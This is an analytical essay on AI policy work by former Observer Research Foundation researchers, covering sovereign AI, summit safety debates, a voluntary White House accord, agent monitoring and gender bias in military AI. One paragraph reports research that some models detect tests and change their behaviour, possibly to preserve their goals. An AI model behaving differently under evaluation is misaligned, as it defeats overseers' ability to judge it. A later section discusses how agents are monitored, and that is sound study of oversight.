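The total looks more precise than it is. Fifteen whole-number scores, averaged in threes, can't add up to 17.5, so the scoring must have included half-points, a rounded figure or a pillar with only two metrics. The paper does describe a pillar as the average of "two to three" metrics at one point. The lowest category, "nascent", covers totals from 0 to 5, but a country that scores 1 on everything already has 5, so only the worst possible result falls into it.

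Equal weighting is a more serious problem, because a country can offset a low score for oversight by building data centres. The framework also measures readiness rather than sovereignty, so a country could score well while relying on imported chips that a foreign government might cut off.

After American pressure in 2023, the Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. Lunate, a company with the same chairman, then took over G42's China fund. Since February 2026, a regional war has also put the UAE's data centres under physical threat from Iran. Ray and her co-authors advise the country to reinforce them and invest in computing capacity outside the region. They also recommend enforceable rules on algorithmic transparency, public consultation, and water and power standards for data centres.

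They advise other countries to copy the UAE's emphasis on AI literacy, yet they cite a LinkedIn index that ranks the UAE last of 20 countries for AI literacy skills. The training programmes may improve that, but some began only in 2026, so it is early to hold them up as a model. Google, which supported the report, runs one of the programmes with the UAE. The UAE's embassy funds other work at the GeoTech Center, and the authors disclose all of this.

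Ray (2026), in *India's AI playbook*, uses a different framework, which covers only the pool of AI workers and what a country needs to develop and keep it, so India has no score comparable to the UAE's 17.5. Ray finds that India directs AI towards practical uses in sectors such as health, farming and education, and that its supply of AI workers is growing quickly. But it loses many of its best graduates to richer countries, and its IT industry may not be able to absorb people with new skills. India's embassy in Washington supported the report.

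The report grew out of a January 2026 event, which Ray described in the Atlantic Council's *How India’s AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint*. One panellist compared the world's AI talent to a pyramid with about 10,000 elite researchers at the top, mostly in the United States and China. India's opportunity is lower down, among product managers and specialists who can fit AI to the needs of a hospital or a port. The discussion produced proposals to give students AI tools, measure how much AI changes the economy, treat internet access and security as part of workforce policy, and make government an early user. These proposals are sensible and would make India better at using AI, but they would not necessarily give it more control over the technology.

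### How much sovereignty is realistic

In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Joshi (2026) also covers India and the UAE and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most states. India's public AI programme had 38,000 specialised chips by early 2026, all from American companies. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, and its break with Chinese suppliers left it more dependent on Washington.

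Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state builds capacity where it can and spreads its dependence across partners. Her example is a February 2026 agreement to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2026) favours a similar approach and warns that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism and wasted public investment.

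Joshi is persuasive about full sovereignty, but her example shows how little a partnership may change. India decides where the data stays and who may use it, while the United States still controls the supply of chips. Managing that dependence takes bargaining power, which the UAE has through its money and India through its huge market. A small, poor country has neither, so "managed interdependence" could leave it simply dependent. Ray's UAE report is more cautious on this point, suggesting that states without much capital might adopt parts of the model gradually or through regional cooperation.

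### Safety and oversight

India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, after summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The organisers chose "impact" as the theme and made safety one of seven topics. Writing for the Atlantic Council in November 2025, Ray argued that safety should be part of all seven.

She gives the example of an AI system that advises small farmers on pests and crops. Its developers might train it to minimise average error, so it would do well in normal weather and badly in extreme weather. For a farmer with no savings, one confident but wrong forecast could do more harm than many good ones could repair. The developers would therefore need to minimise harm under uncertainty rather than average error. This is a good argument for treating safety as part of design, because the failure comes from the choice of goal, and a later inspection of average accuracy would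 miss it.

In her other argument, about advanced models, she cites research, summarised in an update to the International AI Safety Report, suggesting that some systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour. She attributes this to systems trying to preserve their goals and themselves. That is one possible explanation, but a model could also have learned to recognise tests without any such motive. In either case, a government's safety test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

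The summit produced a "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing safety tools and benchmarks, and leading AI companies made voluntary commitments, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), Singh and Ravindran dispute the view that India neglected safety. Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safety, so he was partly defending his own work. The shared tools are useful, but they meet Ray's test only if the people building farm and health systems use them.

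By the autumn Ray was writing about American policy. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord that promised strong internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the accord stated no consequences for a company that ignored it. Three days after the signing, in the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), Ray argued that self-regulation would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Her 2018 proposal was less strict and left the checking to committees inside the military.

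Others disagree about the same weakness. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a route to self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

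Oversight also depends on the judgment of the people who use these systems. In the Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (November 2026), Ray argues that AI can create false certainty by giving fluent answers without showing its uncertainty or reasoning. Her farmer who receives a confident forecast faces this problem, as would a soldier supervising an autonomous weapon in a city, who sees the weapon's choice of target and has seconds to object. Showing the system's uncertainty would probably help the farmer more, because the soldier may not have time to read it.

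## Other alumni, and whether ORF was a training ground

Ray was a junior fellow at ORF before she became deputy director of one of its centres, and she still writes about the questions of accountability she took up there. Her career fits the idea of ORF as a training ground. Sukumar's fits less well, because he was already running the technology team in 2015. Three tests make it easier to compare them with other alumni:

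1. **Early entry:** the person joined ORF before they had an established position in the field.
2. **Work on the subject:** they worked on technology policy while they were there.
3. **Later work that builds on it:** their later posts draw on what they learned or did at ORF.

Someone could pass all three and still owe more to a university or another employer, so passing makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

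### Srikumar and police access to data

Madhulika Srikumar studied law in Gujarat and was publishing at ORF by August 2017. By January 2019 she was an associate fellow and coordinated the Cyber Initiative. Her main subject was how Indian police get evidence held by American companies. *Hitting Refresh* (Mohanty and Srikumar, 2017) examines the causes of delay in that process, drawing on an ORF consultation and interviews with investigators, policymakers and companies.

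American law barred email and messaging companies from giving the content of messages to foreign police unless the request met the American standard of "probable cause". Indian police had to make such requests under a treaty between the two governments. By one Indian estimate, the process took an average of three years and four months.

In *India-US data sharing for law enforcement* (2019), a joint project of the Observer Research Foundation and Georgia Tech, Srikumar and three co-authors proposed a way to avoid the delay. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows a foreign government to sign an agreement that lets its police ask American companies for data directly. India would first have to improve its safeguards, because its criminal procedure code allowed police officers to demand data without a judge's approval. The paper recommended that judges authorise the requests, using powers already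 in the code, and that specialised bodies handle the data.

They also argued against data localisation, which means requiring companies to store data in India. A government committee had proposed it, largely to help the police. The authors replied that an American company must obey American law wherever it keeps its servers. The argument is good and doesn't depend on trusting ORF, although the conclusion also suited the American technology companies among ORF's donors.

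Their proposal would have helped less in one of the cases they used to show the urgency of the problem. False rumours on WhatsApp had led to lynchings and 27 reported deaths, and police couldn't trace the source of the encrypted messages. Faster access to WhatsApp's data wouldn't have helped them do so if the company didn't have that information.

According to New America's *Madhulika Srikumar*, the committee cited Srikumar's earlier research. It recommended localisation anyway, so the citation is weak evidence of influence. She also led ORF's work on AI policy and algorithmic bias, and convened its annual "AI For All" dialogue in Mumbai.

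Srikumar then took a master's degree at Harvard and co-wrote a comparison of 36 sets of AI principles for the university's Berkman Klein Center. After Harvard, she joined the Partnership on AI to lead its work on safety-critical AI. She now heads its AI safety programme, according to her profile from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that she advises.

### When to monitor an AI agent

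An AI agent takes actions through software, such as booking a flight, where a chatbot would only describe how to do it. In September 2025 Srikumar and 12 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, published Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. They argue that developers should monitor agents while they act, so that an agent can stop or a person can step in before a mistake does damage.

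Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and too many alerts can overwhelm the people who read them. The paper therefore proposes deciding how much to monitor an agent based on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what the agent is able to do, which the paper calls its "affordances".

| Factor | Agent that books meetings | Agent that moves money |
|---|---|---|
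| Stakes | Low: a mistake usually wastes someone's time | High: a mistake can cost a customer their savings |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo: the user can move the meeting | Hard to undo: the recipient may already have spent the money |
| What the agent can do | Little, if it follows a fixed procedure with one calendar | A lot, if it chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions |

A company should assess what each agent has permission to do, because the name of its task can mislead. The agent that moves money clearly needs more monitoring, but a meeting agent can also do harm. It may email clients, and the paper counts sending messages as irreversible. If it reads the user's inbox to find a free hour, it may also see medical or financial information, which increases the potential harm. A payment agent that can only pay one electricity bill is much more limited, though its payments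 are still hard to reverse.

The stakes help determine how much monitoring is worthwhile. Reversibility helps determine how soon a check has to happen, because a mistake that someone can undo can often wait for an end-of-day review. The agent's abilities affect how easily its developers can predict what will go wrong.

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) turn the framework into advice for companies. They report that the share of agents' tools that take action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. They want companies to monitor the riskiest uses most heavily.

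One objection is that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that restrictions work only against failures that someone predicted. That is true, but by the logic of the 2025 report, restrictions also reduce the need for monitoring. A failure does less damage if the agent can transfer at most 1,000 rupees a day than if it has no limit. Restrictions are often cheaper too, so it makes sense to set them first and monitor for the failures they don't prevent.

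The harder problem is who decides which uses are risky. A company pays for the monitoring, while its customers may bear much of the loss from a mistake, so it has a reason to classify its agents as low-risk. Srikumar and Nguyen say companies can start sorting their agents by risk without waiting for common standards. That would be quick, but without an outside check, the companies that most wanted to save money would classify their agents least reliably.

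On 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, Srikumar moderated the Partnership on AI's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) panel on monitoring agents. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), she compared AI assurance, the process of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, to a building inspection, saying that people want an independent inspector and not just the builder's word. She also asked Vukosi Marivate, who works on AI for African languages, how well frameworks designed in America, Britain or Singapore suit countries with different languages and conditions.

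That question is the best evidence that her later work builds on her time at ORF. In 2019 New America described her as studying how emerging economies could respond to policies written mostly in the West. Her way of working also carried over. The 2017 report came out of a consultation with companies and officials, and her present team develops its guidance with companies and civil society groups. She passes the first two tests easily and the third more on method and outlook than on subject. Harvard may have contributed as much as ORF to her knowledge of AI governance.

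Her co-author Bedavyasa Mohanty was a junior fellow in the Cyber Initiative, according to Lawfare's *Bedavyasa Mohanty*. In January 2016, ORF published a report he co-wrote on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He rose to associate fellow and later became a public policy manager at WhatsApp, working on privacy and encryption, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Beda Mohanty*. That work follows directly from his research at ORF on how police get data from companies. He passes all three tests, although he now speaks on policy for an American company.

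### Mohan and gender bias in military AI

Shimona Mohan was a research assistant at ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. In *Managing Expectations*, Mohan (2022) asks whether explainable AI, methods that show people why a system produced a result, can do what armed forces expect of it. In *Filling the Blanks*, a study of gender bias in military AI, Mohan (2023) argues that mostly male armies and software companies develop these systems with little thought for how they affect women, and that neither weapons law nor diplomacy corrects the problem.

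Bias can enter through unrepresentative data, the people who label the data, or processing that nobody can inspect. Mohan describes two ways it could kill civilians. An army might use facial recognition to target men and boys, assuming they are fighters. Or a system that is poor at recognising women might mistake them for objects.

Her evidence comes mainly from civilian AI. She cites a study of 133 biased systems, 44 per cent of which showed gender bias. This figure doesn't show how common gender bias is in AI generally, because every system in the sample was biased in some way. She also cites Apple's credit card, which reportedly offered men more credit than women with similar records, but New York's financial regulator investigated and in 2021 reported finding no unlawful discrimination.

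*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is stronger evidence, though for a slightly different danger. It found that commercial software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to about a third of the time. Software that makes this error still detects a person, but if an army treats men as likely fighters, mistaking a woman for a man could make her a target.

Mohan proposes remedies of three kinds:

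- **Technical:** governments should collect more data broken down by gender, and developers should get training on bias, use explainable AI tools to find it, and test how a system might harm different groups.
- **Legal:** when states review a new weapon's legality, they should examine its effects on each gender and include specialists on the subject.
- **Diplomatic:** states should keep gender bias on the agenda of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, and add military AI to their national plans on women, peace and security.

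Better data would help with the second danger but not the first. An army that targets men because they are men has decided to treat them as fighters, and more accurate recognition would help it carry out that decision. The legal remedy is more useful here because reviewers could reject the decision itself. But it is weak in practice, since few countries are known to conduct such reviews, and those that do leave them to the armed forces or their research agencies, with no outside check. Mohan's question about explainable AI also applies to her technical remedy.

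Wording is part of the diplomatic obstacle. Mohan reports that many states in the expert group wanted to replace "gender biases" with the more neutral "social biases". The group's 2021 report mentioned data that could amplify gender or racial bias, but the advance version of its 2023 report didn't mention bias.

She is now a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and has trained officials from more than 75 countries on AI and cybersecurity, according to *Shimona Mohan* (UNIDIR). On the Carnegie India podcast *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Bhatt and Mohan, 2025), she returned to bias and argued for assessing weapons throughout their life, from design to retirement. Her ORF work clearly connects with what she does now.

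But the connection began before ORF. Shimona Mohan's Youth4Disarmament page lists a study of autonomous weapons law that she co-wrote in Geneva in August 2021, and a UNIDIR report on gender and disarmament in South and South-East Asia that she co-wrote that December. Before her first listed ORF paper appeared in August 2022, she had also worked on gender, disarmament and new technology at UNIDIR and completed a master's degree in Geneva.

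Mohan therefore passes all three tests as written, but they show only that her work continued from ORF to UNIDIR, not that ORF started it. She co-wrote all her listed work from 2021 but wrote both ORF papers alone, so ORF probably helped her develop an independent voice in a field she had already chosen.

### Aneja came as an academic

Urvashi Aneja lectured at Oxford and was an associate professor at O.P. Jindal Global University, according to her profile on Authory. In February 2016 the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published a paper she co-wrote on India as a provider of development aid, and in March 2017 it published another on the same subject. Shinn (2017), in *India's Response to State Fragility in Africa*, summarised a third paper, which, like the other two, was not about technology. It argued that India avoided the underlying causes of state fragility in Africa despite its growing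 trade there.

For a time, Urvashi Aneja was simultaneously director of Tandem Research, associate professor at Jindal and visiting fellow at ORF, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dr Urvashi Aneja*. She had founded Tandem in 2017 to study technology and society, and in 2021 she set up Digital Futures Lab, which studies how technology changes societies in India and other developing countries. She leads several international projects on responsible AI, according to IIT Madras' *Urvashi Aneja*.

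Aneja fails the first test, and nothing in these papers suggests that she passes the second. She was interested in developing countries in both periods, but that only weakly connects her work on aid policy to her work on AI governance. ORF gave a platform to a scholar who was already established, which is normal and useful work for a think tank but not training.

She is also one of India's more prominent voices on AI. The Global Network Initiative's *Our Advisors for MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* lists her beside ORF's president, Samir Saran, and CUTS's *The Talk* (2026) lists her on a panel about women and AI at the same summit. A list of ORF's successful alumni would include her, which shows how easily such a list can exaggerate what ORF taught them.

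### Training by design

Srikumar, Mohanty and Mohan learned on the job. ORF has since created a formal programme, the U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program, with ORF America, its Washington affiliate. The first year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, with ten fellows from each country. The fellows met in Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Washington and attended online lectures and workshops. At the last meeting, they visited a Washington research centre to discuss AI security and debated one another's work.

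Sixteen of the 20 wrote chapters for *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation*, edited by Kuehn and Nandi (2025). The chapters cover subjects including chips, weather forecasting, fairness and military AI. Writing a chapter and having outside reviewers criticise it is real training, so the programme does well on the second test.

The fellowship does less well as a starting point for careers. ORF describes the fellows as early- to mid-career, but they included a senior scientist at RAND, a director at EY India, a vice-president of India's open e-commerce network and the director of a government space control centre. These people already had careers, and several had authority over technology programmes. The fellowship gave them contacts in the other country and a reason to write about policy. If one of them becomes a leading adviser on AI, ORF can claim some credit, but not for the person's start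 in the field.

It is too early to apply the third test, because the first group finished only in September 2025. The fellowship shows that ORF now tries to develop people, but it is weak evidence of how ORF treated junior staff in 2016 or 2018, when Mohanty and Ray were there.

### The missing comparison

The alumni in these cases are easy to find because they did well. Institutions publish biographies mentioning ORF when former researchers speak at their events or join their staff. A junior fellow who left after a year to practise tax law probably has no biography of this kind. Mohan's figure for gender bias has the same selection problem.

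If ORF had hired 40 junior technology researchers over ten years and five had become prominent, that rate of one in eight might be excellent or ordinary, depending on how many people from similar institutes did as well. ORF's actual rate can't be calculated because there is no public list of its former junior staff.

A high success rate among alumni wouldn't prove that ORF taught them much. A well-known think tank in the capital can choose among strong applicants, many of whom would have succeeded elsewhere. Srikumar and Mohanty arrived with law degrees, and Mohan with a master's degree and UN experience. But Srikumar worked at ORF before Harvard, when a first policy job could still change her direction, so ORF is more likely to have shaped her career than Mohan's.

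A young lawyer could also learn about cross-border data sharing at other Indian institutes. Sinha, Hickok and colleagues wrote *Cross Border Data-Sharing and India* at the Centre for Internet and Society, on the same treaty process that Srikumar studied. Parsheera and Jha (2020) covered it for Carnegie in *Cross-Border Data Access for Law Enforcement* and reached a similar conclusion, that India could lead talks on data agreements if it reformed its surveillance laws.

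ORF was the local partner for Srikumar's 2019 fellowship at New America, a Washington think tank, so her employer may have helped her find it. But New America (2019) also chose fellows from the Centre for Internet and Society and the Centre for Policy Research, and it listed only one of the ten fellows, Srikumar, as working at ORF.

ORF may have offered its researchers access to government that is less common elsewhere. Basu Chandola, an associate fellow there, went on secondment to the secretariat of the 2026 AI summit, where he worked on research, drafting and negotiations, according to ORF Middle East's *Basu Chandola*. He had earlier worked with the secretariat for India's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Mohan worked for the secretariat of Think20, the G20's forum for think tanks. Writing issue briefs rarely teaches people how to negotiate an international text, and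 junior researchers elsewhere may find secretariat posts harder to get. A comparison of staff careers at the three institutes could test whether they do.
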